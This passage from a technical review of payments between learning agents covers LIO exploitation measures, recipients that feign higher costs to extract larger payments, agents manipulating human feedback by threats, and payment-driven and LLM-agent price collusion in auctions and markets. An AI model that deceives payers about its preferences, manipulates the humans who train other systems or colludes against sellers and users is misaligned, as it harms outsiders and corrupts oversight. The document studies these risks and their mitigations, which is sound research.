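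The recipient in the example ends with about 0, the same as if it had done nothing. A no-regret learner cannot do worse than that in the long run, because always choosing action 1 would have earned it 0. It is similarly protected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where always defecting yields at least −2 whatever the giver does. With a payment of 1.2, each paid round puts cooperation ahead by 0.2 and each unpaid round sets it back by 1, so five paid rounds offset one unpaid round. The average payment over those six rounds is exactly 1, and the giver would have done about as well by steadily paying slightly more than 1. The giver gains nothing by stopping because the Prisoner's Dilemma has no middle action, like action 2, for the recipient to fall back on. An ordinary policy-gradient recipient that has almost stopped exploring lacks the no-regret guarantee and can lose far more.

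A payer can't do better with a changing offer than with the best constant one if the recipient is a no-swap-regret learner. Such a learner checks, for each action, whether a different action would have done better in the rounds where it used that one. In the example, the recipient used action 2 only while the payer was offering nothing, so switching to action 1 in those rounds would have saved 1/6 each time. However, this protection can also prevent gains for the recipient. Guruganesh and colleagues show that in some contract problems, the payer's changing offer leaves a mean-based recipient better off too.

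The payer also has to know when the interaction will end. If the example ran for another $T$ rounds with no new offers, the recipient would do nothing in them and the payer's average would fall from 5/12 to 5/24, below what a constant offer earns. The paper proves that as the range of possible end times widens, the advantage the payer can guarantee shrinks towards zero, though some remains for any fixed range. A builder can reduce this advantage by hiding the length of a run from the payer.

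### Measuring exploitation in Escape Room

Yang and colleagues left open how to prevent an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, took up the question with a measure of exploitation for each agent $i$ in each training episode $t$:

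$$e^i_t=\max\big(0,\;G^i_{t,\text{AC}}-G^i_{t,\text{LIO}}\big)$$

$G_{\text{AC}}$ is the agent's return when all agents are independent actor-critic learners without payments. $G_{\text{LIO}}$ is its return, counting payments, when they use LIO. The measure is positive when the agent would have done better without the payment channel. Because it is computed for one agent at a time, it is also positive when everyone loses, so a tester has to check separately that someone else gained.

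The measure depends heavily on how well the independent learners do. In the original Escape Room, where the door is worth 10, they learn to go to the closed door and lose 1 each. The measure would therefore be zero for an unpaid lever-puller, which also loses 1. Chelărescu therefore reduced the door reward to 1.1. With so little to gain at the door, independent learners stay at the start and get 0, which is the best they can do without cooperating.

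Two LIO agents with default settings did cooperate in this version. One collected the door reward, while the other kept going to the lever after the payments stopped and ended below 0. Chelărescu explains this much as Yang and colleagues do, saying that the giver learns to cut a costly payment as long as the recipient's behaviour doesn't change.

Chelărescu then gave each agent an action that discards incoming payments, though the giver still bore the cost of a discarded payment. Chelărescu hoped givers would learn to offer at least what the work was worth to the recipient. Exploitation did fall, but so did cooperation, and both agents ended up at the start with 0.

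The narrow range of payments that benefit both agents helps explain why. The recipient loses 1 by pulling the lever and the giver earns 1.1 at the door, so the payment must lie between 1 and 1.1. LIO's network can output any payment from 0 to 2, so only a twentieth of its range is acceptable, compared with half in the original game, where any payment from 1 to 2 is acceptable. Exploration narrows the range further. With the default settings, 10% of actions remain random, so the recipient misses the lever about once in 15 attempts, and a giver that has already walked to the door loses 1 each time. That alone lowers the highest payment that still benefits the giver from 1.1 to about 1.03.

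Refusal was also poorly suited to the problem. LIO payments are never negative, so discarding one can only lower the recipient's immediate reward. Refusing helps only if it keeps the recipient from learning a habit that the giver will later stop paying for, and an ordinary learner finds that delayed benefit as hard to discover as the benefit of giving. The exploited lever-puller needed to stop pulling the lever, which it could already do. Chelărescu suggests that recipients could instead learn when to refuse the way LIO agents learn what to pay, by looking ahead through a policy update.

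### A harvester that pays too much

In the thesis's Cleanup experiment, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked apples and paid the cleaner. The cleaner's return was about +100 and the harvester's about −60, whereas independent learners got about +5 each. By Chelărescu's measure, the harvester was exploited by 65 and the cleaner by zero. When the harvester reduced its payments enough to earn a positive return, the cleaner stopped cleaning, and the pair never settled into a stable division of labour.

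The thesis kept LIO's defaults, under which an episode lasts 50 steps and a giver can pay at most 2 per step, so one agent can pay another at most 100 per episode. The harvester apparently paid close to the maximum at almost every step. The two returns add up to 40, which suggests that the agents collected about 40 apples. Any total payment between 5 and 35 would have left both agents better off than independent learners, so a narrow acceptable range cannot explain this failure as it might in Escape Room. A more likely cause is the cost weight, which at its default value in this game barely penalizes the giver for its payments.

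Yang and colleagues measured LIO's success in Cleanup by extrinsic reward. By that measure, this run also succeeded, with about 40 apples instead of 10.

The cleaner may not have been bargaining. An ordinary learner goes back to picking apples whenever that earns more than cleaning, and to the giver this looks the same as a refusal to work for less. Deliberately holding out could earn a recipient more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a giver that defects and pays 1.2, a recipient that defects until the payment reaches 1.8 loses 0.2 per round while it waits and gains 0.6 per round afterwards. It makes up the loss from a ten-round wait in four rounds. The giver should agree, since it gets −1.8 if it pays 1.8 and −2 if it refuses. A recipient trained by the ordinary policy gradient is unlikely to find this strategy, because defecting lowers its return in every episode until the giver adjusts.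 An agent trained to shape how others learn could find it.

### Imitating a recipient that needs more

When a giver tailors payments to each recipient, a recipient can also hold out by acting as if it were harder to persuade. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a regulator that pays travellers to cycle. Committed drivers need larger payments than people who already like cycling, so a cyclist might act like a driver to attract a larger offer. An agent can make a false report under an exchange rule such as DRIVE without giving anything up, but a cyclist who imitates a driver has to act against their own preferences.

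In the model, a traveller of type $k$ who is offered a payment $y$ cycles with probability

$$p_k(y)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{d_k+y}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $d_k$ is how much that type prefers cycling to the alternatives (negative for drivers), and $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. After each trip the regulator works out which type makes the traveller's past choices most probable and offers the payment it has set for that type.

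Araldo and colleagues split the advantage of imitation into a gain and a cost. The cost is what a true cyclist (type 0) loses at a given payment by choosing as type $r$ would:

$$\big(p_0(y)-p_r(y)\big)\,(d_0+y)$$

The gain is the value of the larger offers that the imitation attracts. They prove that in round $t$ the gain is at most

$$R_r\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)\,D_r}$$

Here $R_r$ is how much more an imitator would get from the largest payment than from the smallest. $D_r$ is the greatest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two types' choices in one round, a measure of how strongly a single choice tells them apart. If $C_{\min}$ is the smallest cost of imitation at any payment on offer, imitation cannot be worthwhile in any round with

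$$t<1+\frac{2}{D_r}\left(\frac{C_{\min}}{R_r}\right)^2$$

When two types behave almost alike, $D_r$ is small, and an imitator can do little to change how the regulator classifies it. A regulator that cannot easily tell types apart matches payments to people less accurately but is also harder to manipulate.

Araldo and colleagues fitted the model to records of real trips in London and simulated 100 runs of 18 trips. They found three types, which favoured bicycles, public transport and cars, and the regulator's payments for them were £0, £0.15 and £0.91 per bicycle trip. The table gives a cyclist's results, in pounds over 18 trips, for imitating a driver:

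| How the regulator identifies the type | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes what the traveller reports | 10.04 | 0 | 10.04 |
| Learns from the traveller's choices | 0.49 | 3.36 | −2.87 |

At the highest payment, a cyclist that only claims to be a driver still cycles on 59% of trips and collects about £0.53 per trip. One that also behaves like a driver cycles on 5% of trips and collects about £0.04. Most of this difference arises because the regulator pays only for trips by bicycle. With the fitted values, the bound rules out profitable imitation for the first 25 rounds. Waiting longer does not make imitation profitable, because the gain cannot exceed $R_r$, about £0.05 per round, while the cost is at least £0.17.

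The model assumes that a traveller picks one type and imitates it in every round. Araldo and colleagues deliberately exclude planning by reinforcement learning, so their result does not cover a trained recipient, which could imitate another type for a while and then change its behaviour. The London types also differ widely from one another, whereas the recipient that holds out for 1.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma differs from the type it imitates only in its price, so it gives up only 0.2 per round.

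### Learning a recipient's preferences by paying it

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a payer can find out what any no-regret recipient really needs, even if the payer knows only the range in which the recipient's utilities lie. The payer can't just raise and lower the payment for an action until the recipient begins to choose it, because the recipient's current choice also reflects earlier payments. A recipient that has so far done much better than it would have with any fixed action can behave arbitrarily for a long time and still have no regret.

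The method of Zhang and colleagues pits the payer against the recipient in a zero-sum game. With $m$ actions, the payments always add up to $m$, and each lies between 0 and 2. The payer starts by offering 1 for every action. After each round it lowers the payments for the actions the recipient chose, in proportion to how likely each was, and then adjusts all the payments to restore the total:

$$p^{t+1}=\Pi\big(p^t-\eta\,x^t\big)$$

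Here $x^t$ is the recipient's action probabilities, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ denotes the adjustment. The recipient moves towards the action that currently has the highest total of utility and payment, and the payer keeps reducing the payment for that action. On average, the payments settle where every action is worth the same to the recipient, so the difference in payment between any two actions offsets the difference in the recipient's own utilities.

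If the giver always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient gets −3 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, before any payment. The payments for the two actions must add up to 2, and they settle at 1.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting, so the recipient ends up with −1.5 either way. The payments differ by 1 because that is the reward the recipient loses by cooperating.

For a single recipient, learning all the utilities to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(m^3+C^2m^2)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $C$ measures how slowly the recipient's regret shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds. With several recipients, the payer studies one at a time. It sends the others signals that recommend particular actions and pays them 2 for complying, which keeps their behaviour nearly constant. The number of rounds then grows polynomially with the number of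 combinations of actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that it must grow at least in proportion to that number, which doubles with every additional two-action agent. The payer also spends money while learning, about 1 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma example.

Once the giver knows the utilities, it can calculate the smallest payments that support its preferred outcome and add a small margin for estimation error. For example, a giver that knows the recipient's cost is exactly 1 can pay 1.01 and keep almost the whole gain. Zhang and colleagues prove that over $T$ rounds the giver's average result falls short of the best achievable equilibrium by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. They also prove that the giver cannot do better than that equilibrium against some no-regret learners, so it can earn extra profit by paying first and then stopping only if it faces a weaker learner.

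The guarantee assumes that recipients have no regret with respect to their real utilities. A recipient that learned as if cooperation cost it 1.4 would drive the payments to 1.7 and 0.3. Because this method leads recipients to choose each action about equally often, the deceptive recipient's average reward during the learning phase would still be −1.5, no lower than an honest learner's. Afterwards the giver would offer it a little over 1.4 instead of a little over 1. Imitation was expensive for the London cyclist because the regulator paid for only one option, and paying for every action removes most of that expense. The giver could detect the deception only if it already knew that cooperation cost the recipient less than 1.4.

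### Changing what another agent learns to pursue

An agent can also change another agent's learned goal without paying that agent. If the other agent learns its goal from human feedback, the first can influence the goal by influencing the human. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) argue in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that agents may therefore have reason to manipulate one another's learned reward functions through the people who train them.

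Their example has two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant that must learn what its human wants. The two humans want different proportions of two types of vaccine. A team's reward is $wN_1+(1-w)N_2$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers produced and $w$ is the human's preference for the first type. The humans say which type they prefer, and the assistants then produce either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can make a binding threat to destroy all the vaccines. The other team's human then does best to give in and provide no truthful feedback, so that team's assistant learns a different reward.

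Ward and colleagues propose building each assistant to assume that all humans want similar things. Producing 50 of each type is worth 50 to everyone, while producing 90 of the first type is worth $90w$, which is more only if $w$ exceeds 5/9. If the two humans prefer different types but their values of $w$ differ by less than 1/18, both values must lie within 1/18 of one half, so 50 of each is better for both teams. The assistant that could have made the threat can now use the other human's honest answer, so it gains more by listening than by interfering.

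The argument rests on this constructed example, with no trained agents. The remedy's assumption may also be false, and an assistant may value control over the other team more than information from it. A forum post with the same title, *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), sets out the idea informally. In a comment there, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the benefit is temporary, because once the assistant has learned all it can about its own human's preferences, it can learn nothing more from the other human's answers and the reason to manipulate returns. Ward acknowledged the problem and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption.

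The post also shows that if a manipulator can make a target behave in any way, and chooses that behaviour without regard to the target's preferences, an observer can learn nothing about those preferences from the target's behaviour. The same holds if the observer cannot tell whether manipulation is taking place. Real manipulators have less control, but even a modest side payment can distort an estimate. If a third agent secretly pays the recipient 0.5 per round to defect, the procedure of Zhang and colleagues will put the cost of cooperation at 1.5 instead of 1. That is the correct price for buying cooperation while the side payment lasts, but it misrepresents the recipient's own preferences.

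## When payments between agents become collusion

When bidders in an auction pay one another to bid low, their gain comes from the seller. Kolumbus and colleagues show that agents will do this if they learn to maximise their own payoffs and their users let them pay one another, even if nobody designed them to collude.

### The payment game

In the model, each user first sets a payment rule for their agent, aiming for the highest long-run average payoff after payments. Under this rule, agent $i$ pays agent $j$ an amount $p_{ij}(s)$, up to some large maximum, after a round in which the agents took the actions $s$. The agents then play the same game for $T$ rounds under these rules. Each agent learns only how to act, based on its payoff plus the payments it receives minus those it makes.

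The agents are no-regret learners. If $v_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff after payments, its regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_i(a,s^t_{-i})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}v_i(s^t)$$

The first sum is what the agent's best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the others, and the second is what the agent did earn. For a no-regret learner, this difference grows more slowly than $T$. Hedge, a common mean-based algorithm of this type, chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda V_a}$, where $V_a$ is the action's running total and $\lambda$ is a learning rate.

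No-regret learners are easy to steer with payments. If the payments make one action best whatever the other agents do, a no-regret agent ends up choosing it in nearly every round.

### When a user gains by paying

Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user can gain by introducing payments while nobody else pays. Suppose that without payments the agents settle on an average outcome $x$, and user $i$ would prefer the outcome $y$. To get $y$, the user has to pay every other agent just enough that no other action would be better for it. The user also has to keep their own agent to its part in $y$, and can do this by making it pay the others a large sum for any other action. The agent learns to avoid this penalty, so it costs the user almost nothing in the long run.

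Let $w$ be the total payoff of all the agents in the game, and let $u_j^{BR}(y)$ be the most that agent $j$ could get without payments when the others play their parts in $y$. User $i$ gains by paying for $y$ if

$$w(y)-w(x)>\sum_{j\neq i}\big[u_j^{BR}(y)-u_j(x)\big]$$

Each of the other agents goes from $u_j(x)$ to about $u_j^{BR}(y)$, so the condition requires the total gain to be larger than the part the payer must leave to the others.

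In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, the two agents' rewards total −4 when both defect. If the payer defects and the recipient cooperates, the total rises by 1 to −3. The recipient could get −2 by defecting, the same as under mutual defection, so the right-hand side is 0 and the payer can keep almost the whole gain. Mutual cooperation would raise the total by 2, but the recipient could then get 0 by defecting, which is 2 more than under mutual defection, so the payer would have to leave the recipient the whole gain. A self-interested payer therefore buys only one-sided cooperation.

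If the better outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, the payer may not have to pay anything in the long run. For example, if both agents in the medium-risk Stag Hunt have learned to forage, one user can set a rule that whenever their agent forages, it pays the other agent 8. Foraging now gives the paying agent 1 − 8 = −7, which is worse than the −6 it gets by hunting alone, so it learns to hunt. The other agent then gets 2 by hunting and 1 by foraging, so it learns to hunt too, and the payments stop. When agents chose their own gifts, they reached mutual hunting in only about a fifth of runs of this game. The rule is more reliable because the agent cannot learn to drop it.

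In both games the payment raises the total payoff, but $w$ includes only the payoffs of the agents in the game. If the agents are bidders in an auction, their total also rises when the price falls, and the condition doesn't include the seller's loss.

### A second-price auction

Suppose two agents bid for one item per round in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The item is worth 1 to bidder 1 and 0.5 to bidder 2. If both bid what the item is worth to them, bidder 1 wins and pays 0.5. Bidder 1 and the seller each gain 0.5, and bidder 2 gets nothing.

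Bidder 1's user now sets a payment rule. If agent 1 bids exactly 1, it pays agent 2 a tiny amount, say 0.01, when agent 2 bids zero. If agent 1 bids anything else, it pays agent 2 a large penalty, say 5. Bidding 1 is then best for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, because every other bid costs it 5. Agent 2 would therefore have to pay 1 to win an item it values at 0.5. Zero is the only losing bid that earns it anything, so it learns to bid zero. Bidder 1 wins every auction at a price of zero and keeps 0.99 after paying agent 2. The seller collects revenue only while the agents are still learning.

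The scheme depends on the penalty, even though agent 1 never pays it after learning. Without the penalty, any positive bid would win against a bid of zero, so agent 1 would have no reason to keep bidding 1. If its bids drifted down to 0.2, agent 2 could win at that price and make 0.3, far more than the payment for staying out. Agent 2 can't profitably compete with the high bid, so a small payment is enough to keep it out. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that agent 1 would accept payment from bidder 2's user to bid lower only if the lower bid still won almost every auction. They extend the rule to any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ.

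The drop from 0.5 to 0 overstates the payments' effect. According to Kolumbus and colleagues, no-regret learners in this auction reach a degree of tacit collusion even without payments, rather than settling on truthful bidding, so the seller already gets less than 0.5.

### A first-price auction

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so bidder 1 would have to pay any high bid it won with while trying to discourage its rival. With standard learners and no payments between the bidders, bidder 1 wins at a price of about 0.5, the same result as truthful bidding in the second-price auction.

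Suppose bidder 1's user pays agent 2 0.25 whenever agent 2 bids zero. Agent 2 no longer has a reason to bid above 0.25, because winning at a higher price would leave it with less than the payment. Agent 1 could therefore win every auction by bidding 0.25, since ties go to bidder 1. But when agent 2 mostly bids zero, agent 1 can save money by bidding less, and when agent 1 bids low too often, agent 2 can earn more by outbidding it. The bids settle into a random mix between 0 and 0.25. The probabilities that agent 1 and agent 2 bid $x$ or less are

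$$F_1(x)=\frac{0.25}{0.5-x},\qquad G_2(x)=\frac{0.75}{1-x}$$

Agent 1 bids zero half the time and agent 2 three quarters of the time. If agent 2 bids some $x$ above zero, it earns $(0.5-x)F_1(x)=0.25$ on average, exactly what it gets for bidding zero. Agent 1 earns $(1-x)G_2(x)=0.75$ from the auction whatever it bids in this range. It pays 0.25 three quarters of the time, which leaves 0.5625. The seller receives the higher of the two bids, which averages

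$$\int_0^{0.25}\big(1-F_1(x)\,G_2(x)\big)\,dx\approx 0.098$$

The table compares the average results per auction:

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, truthful bids | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second-price, 0.01 for a zero bid | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First-price, no payments | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First-price, 0.25 for a zero bid | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.098 |

The last row adds up to only 0.91 because agent 2 wins about 18% of the auctions, and the item is worth half as much to bidder 2 as to bidder 1. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that the value lost this way never exceeds about 9% of the item's full value, and the values used here are close to the worst case.

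A payment of $\eta$ for a zero bid raises bidder 1's payoff by $\eta(0.5-\eta)$. The best payment is 0.25, but any amount between 0 and 0.5 raises it, so the user needs only a rough idea of what the item is worth to the rival.

To check the formulas, Kolumbus and colleagues simulated 100,000 auctions between two Hedge agents with these values and this payment. The agents' bids closely followed the predicted distributions. In further simulations with other values, each agent also won about as often as predicted. Two other learning algorithms gave similar results, and repeated simulations differed very little. This is good evidence of how learners respond to such a payment, but the researchers set the payment rule, so no agent learned to offer one.

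The general theorem is also weaker than the result in the example. Bidder 2's user may respond with their own rule, so the bidding may not end at 0.098. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that both bidders do better in every equilibrium of the two-bidder payment game than they would without payments. Bidder 1 gets at least 0.5625, because its user could always return any payments received and use the rule above. That leaves the seller with less than 0.4375.

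With more bidders, the paper proves only that someone gains by paying, and competition can make the gain very small. For example, if a third bidder values the item at 0.4, the corresponding rule pays 0.05 to bidder 2 for bidding no higher than 0.4. The top two bidders then bid between 0.4 and 0.45, and bidder 1's payoff rises by only about 0.004.

### Why outsiders have no protection

In a two-player payment game, no equilibrium leaves either user worse off than they would be without payments. A user who was worse off could change their rule so that their agent returned every payment it received and made no others. The payments would cancel, the agents would learn to play the original game, and the user would get their original payoff. Since this change would benefit the user, the starting point was not an equilibrium.

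A seller cannot do this, because the bidders pay each other and the seller has nothing to return. A player in the game can be equally helpless. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies a game called Matching, in which three players each choose one of two actions. If all three match, each gets 1/3. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each.

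Suppose player 3 always makes the same choice. Players 1 and 2 would get 1/2 each if they both chose the other action, but either would get nothing by switching alone. Independent learners ended up matching player 3 unless they started out already allied. With a payment rule, player 1's user could get both to switch by imposing a large penalty on player 1 for matching player 3 and offering player 2 a tiny payment for switching too. Players 1 and 2 would then get about 1/2 each, while player 3 would fall from 1/3 to 0.

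Players 1 and 2 face a social dilemma, which the payment resolves as it would in a Stag Hunt. The total is fixed, so all of their gain comes from player 3. Among 1,000 randomly generated three-player games with a fixed total, 54% contained such a dilemma for two players when the third followed some fixed policy. A channel that passes every test with two agents may therefore still help two agents combine against a third.

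### What the theorems assume

In these proofs, each user knows the game, including what the item is worth to every bidder, and takes the other users' rules into account. The rules are binding and stay fixed until the agents have finished learning. The payoffs are averages over a very long run, so they are of little use for predicting payoffs in a market where bidders come and go every few hundred rounds. Kolumbus and colleagues also do not model how users would find an equilibrium.

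The second-price result holds for any no-regret learners, while the first-price result requires mean-based learners such as Hedge. Users choose the payments in both auctions, so the theorems do not show that a learned incentive function like LIO's would learn the same payments.

### Bots that pay for a place in the queue

On blockchains, trading bots already make payments that depend on what another program does. A blockchain records transactions in blocks, and whoever proposes the next block can choose their order. *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a report by the European Union's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains how operators called searchers profit from this by running bots that scan the public list of pending transactions. In a sandwich attack, a bot finds a user who is about to make a large purchase, buys the same asset first, which raises the price, and sells after the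 user has bought. The searcher pays the proposer to put the transactions in this order. The user, who has no part in that payment, gets a worse price and may never learn why.

Sandwich attacks on Ethereum brought in an average of US$16.8 million a month. A single program on Solana, another blockchain, made 1.55 million sandwich transactions in 30 days, for a profit of about $13.4 million. ESMA warns that such figures are incomplete, partly because the payments are hard to interpret. A high fee may mean only that someone is in a hurry, and an attacker can split an attack between several wallets. Bots also pay for position when they exploit price differences between exchanges, which can make the market more efficient.

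Searchers often pay proposers 90% or more of their revenue because many searchers compete for the same opportunity. In the second-price auction, bidder 1 kept nearly everything because no one else could make agent 2 an offer. Who profits from a collusive payment therefore depends on which side has more competition. The example shows that conditional payments can become routine in a real market, but it doesn't show that learning agents would invent them, because ESMA does not describe how the bots came to make these payments.

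### Agents that reward each other for nothing

Payments can also work against the designer, as Lupu and Precup warned about gifts that are not deducted from the giver's own reward. If two agents gave each other a reward of 1 at every step, each would collect 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode without picking any apples.

This state is harder for learners to reach than it looks. A free gift doesn't change the giver's own reward, so an ordinary learner has a reason to give more only if its partner gives more in return.

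Suppose a gift of size $g$ costs the giver $cg$, where $c=0$ for a free gift and $c=1$ for a balanced one. Suppose also that giving now raises the probability that the partner gives $g$ at the next step by $\delta$. Giving then pays if

$$\gamma\,\delta>c$$

With free gifts, any reciprocity makes giving worthwhile unless giving uses up a turn. In that case, $\gamma\delta g$ must exceed what the agent would have earned with the turn. If picking apples earns 0.1 per step on average and a gift is worth 1, giving is the better choice when the partner returns slightly more than one gift in ten. With balanced gifts, the condition can never hold, because a return gift comes later and neither $\gamma$ nor $\delta$ exceeds 1. Two agents that exchange balanced gifts also leave their combined reward unchanged, so they cannot both gain from the exchange alone. A partial charge weakens the incentive to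 exchange gifts but does not remove it. For example, two agents that reliably return each other's gifts still profit at $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$. A fixed budget limits the damage because an agent with 40 to give away per episode can add at most 40 to its partner's reward.

Reciprocity is hard to start because an agent gains from giving only after its partner has learned to respond to gifts, and the partner has no reason to respond until the first agent has learned to respond too. Random exploration might get it started, especially when giving doesn't reduce the giver's own reward and nothing else discourages it.

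No published experiment appears to show agents learning to inflate each other's rewards with gifts they are free to withhold. Gifting faded in Lupu and Precup's experiment and dropped sharply in Kölle and colleagues' experiment with the game of Chicken. These results are only weak evidence that the risk of collusion is small, because the agents in both experiments could not see one another's gifts, which made reciprocity unlikely. Lupu and Precup have proposed studying agents that learn from peer rewards alone, which would be a more direct test.

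Two results come close. One is the idle exchange of oversized MATE tokens in Harvest, where the designer's protocol supplied the reciprocity and the agents only had to learn to stay near each other. The other is from a three-player game in Hughes and colleagues' 2020 paper, in which players can give away game pieces. Independent learners stopped giving, but when one of the other players was a scripted bot that returned gifts, a learner gave to it, and the two shared the win at the third player's expense. A learner can therefore discover that giving benefits it once someone else reciprocates, though these gifts decided who won and were not themselves reward.

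LIO has some protection against this problem because the objective that trains its incentive function leaves out the payments the giver receives. Adding those payments would remove the protection.

### Collusion without payments

Removing the payment channel does not rule out collusion. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers repeatedly set prices and learned to keep them high. They usually captured about 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made, without exchanging money or messages.

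Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, explain which learners can do this in the same kind of market. A Q-learner counts future rewards, so it can learn that cutting its price today leads to a price war tomorrow. Nisan and Zerah prove that agents cannot collude if they learn to avoid any action that has almost always done worse than some other action. Two such agents end up within two price steps of the competitive price. All mean-based learners belong to this class. No-regret learning alone does not prevent collusion, since Nisan and Zerah also construct no-regret learners that reach arbitrarily high prices.

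In the first-price auction, however, mean-based learners colluded once one user paid for zero bids. The proof covers only markets without payments, so this result does not contradict it. The learners still avoid actions that consistently earn less, but payments change which actions earn less. Choosing learners that cannot collude on their own therefore does not protect against collusion if they can pay one another.

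Sellers based on large language models can also push up prices without payments. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, placed five buyers and five sellers in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was 90. In half of the 20 sessions, the sellers could send one another messages:

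| | Average trade price | Total seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Without messages | 87.71 | 613 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for prices above 90, and their asking prices grew more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices were not above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The difference in trade prices is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The higher prices also didn't increase profits. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that sellers with messages sold roughly 43 lots per session, compared with nearly 80 for those without. When the sellers' instructions included a demand from management for healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose to 96.26, but total profit was only 378. Unlike bidder 1, whose payment compensates bidder 2, these sellers had no way to compensate one another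 for lost sales.

Buyers can also collude. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language models bid for shares of a resource, and each received a share proportional to its bid. If two agents that value the whole resource at 2 both bid 0.5, each makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and make 0.9 each, while the operator's income falls from 1 to 0.2. The agents learned to lower their bids together, but their instructions had explained the advantage and suggested how to signal it, so the result doesn't show that they would think of the plan on their own.

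Collusion of this kind seems easiest between similar agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical agents that valued future profit highly kept prices above the competitive level, and differences between the agents weakened the effect. An instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found a warning in the prompt less effective because it lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the sellers expected damages for overpricing brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that set random prices lowered prices the most.

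## Setting costs, budgets and binding promises

A designer can make exploitation and collusion harder by choosing what a payment costs the giver, how much an agent may pay, and whether it can go back on an offer. Most of these rules prevent one failure at the risk of another. For example, a charge that discourages wasteful payments also discourages useful ones.

### Who bears the charge

LIO charges payments to the incentive function but not to the policy. The charge can then change what the agent pays, but the rest of the agent may not learn of a loss. The harvester that ended at about −60 in Cleanup had apparently collected some 40 apples and paid its partner about 100. Its policy learned only from the 40, so nothing in its training showed that picking apples beside a paid cleaner was losing it reward. If LIO had also deducted the payments from the policy's reward, the agent might have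 learned to do some of the cleaning itself. It might equally have learned to avoid situations in which paying is worthwhile, because the benefit of a payment comes only in later episodes. Agents that spend real money need a running total of what they have paid, whichever part of them learns from the charge.

### The cost weight

The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily payments count against the giver, and Yang and colleagues found training sensitive to it. Early on, the cost of a payment is immediate and certain, while the benefit depends on recipients that have yet to respond. A large weight therefore drives payments to zero before they can work. With a weight of 0, a giver has no reason to withhold payments that achieve nothing. The settings differed widely between games:

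| Game | Cost weight | Cap on each payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 3 |
| Escape Room | 1, with a separate optimiser | 2 |
| Cleanup | 0.0001 | 2 |

The cost weight of 1 in Escape Room penalises the giver less than it suggests. One optimiser updated the incentive function for the benefit of paying, at a learning rate of 0.001, and another updated it for the cost, at 0.0001. Both optimisers were Adam, which divides each gradient by its own recent size. Multiplying the cost by a constant therefore hardly changes the update, and a weight of 5 would have had nearly the same effect as a weight of 1. The balance between benefit and cost depends instead on the ratio of the two learning rates. A builder who copies the weight of 1 into a program with a single optimiser will penalise the giver far more.

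In Cleanup, a payment of 2 lowers the giver's learning objective by 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002, while an apple raises it by 1. Even if the giver paid the maximum at all 50 steps, 100 in total, the total reduction would be at most 0.01, or 1% of what one apple adds. Payments are therefore barely penalized even in training the incentive function, which may be why the harvester overspent. This explanation is inferred from the settings, and repeating the experiment with only the 0.0001 weight changed would test it.

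A single weight is unlikely to suit all of training. In the exact calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a giver charged in full ($\alpha = 1$) starts to cut its payment once the recipient cooperates more than a fifth of the time. For other weights this threshold is $0.2/\alpha$, so at any weight below 0.2 the payment grows until it reaches the cap, no matter how often the recipient cooperates. If the recipient learns ten times more slowly, the cutoff is 0.02 instead of 0.2. The right weight therefore depends on the recipient's learning rate, which a giver with a different owner may not know.

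Yang and colleagues suggest adapting the weight during training. A designer could start the weight at 0 and raise it once recipients respond, but the higher charge would then give the giver a reason to stop paying. Counting the benefit over a longer period addresses the cause. Suppose the giver keeps its payments fixed for $K$ updates and counts its extrinsic reward after each one. Payments in the first episode then get credit for $K$ later episodes, and payments in the last episode get credit for one, so the average is $(K+1)/2$. In the example above, nine updates would raise the threshold at full charge from a fifth to 1. This figure is rough because it ignores the limit on how far a probability can rise.

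### Payment caps

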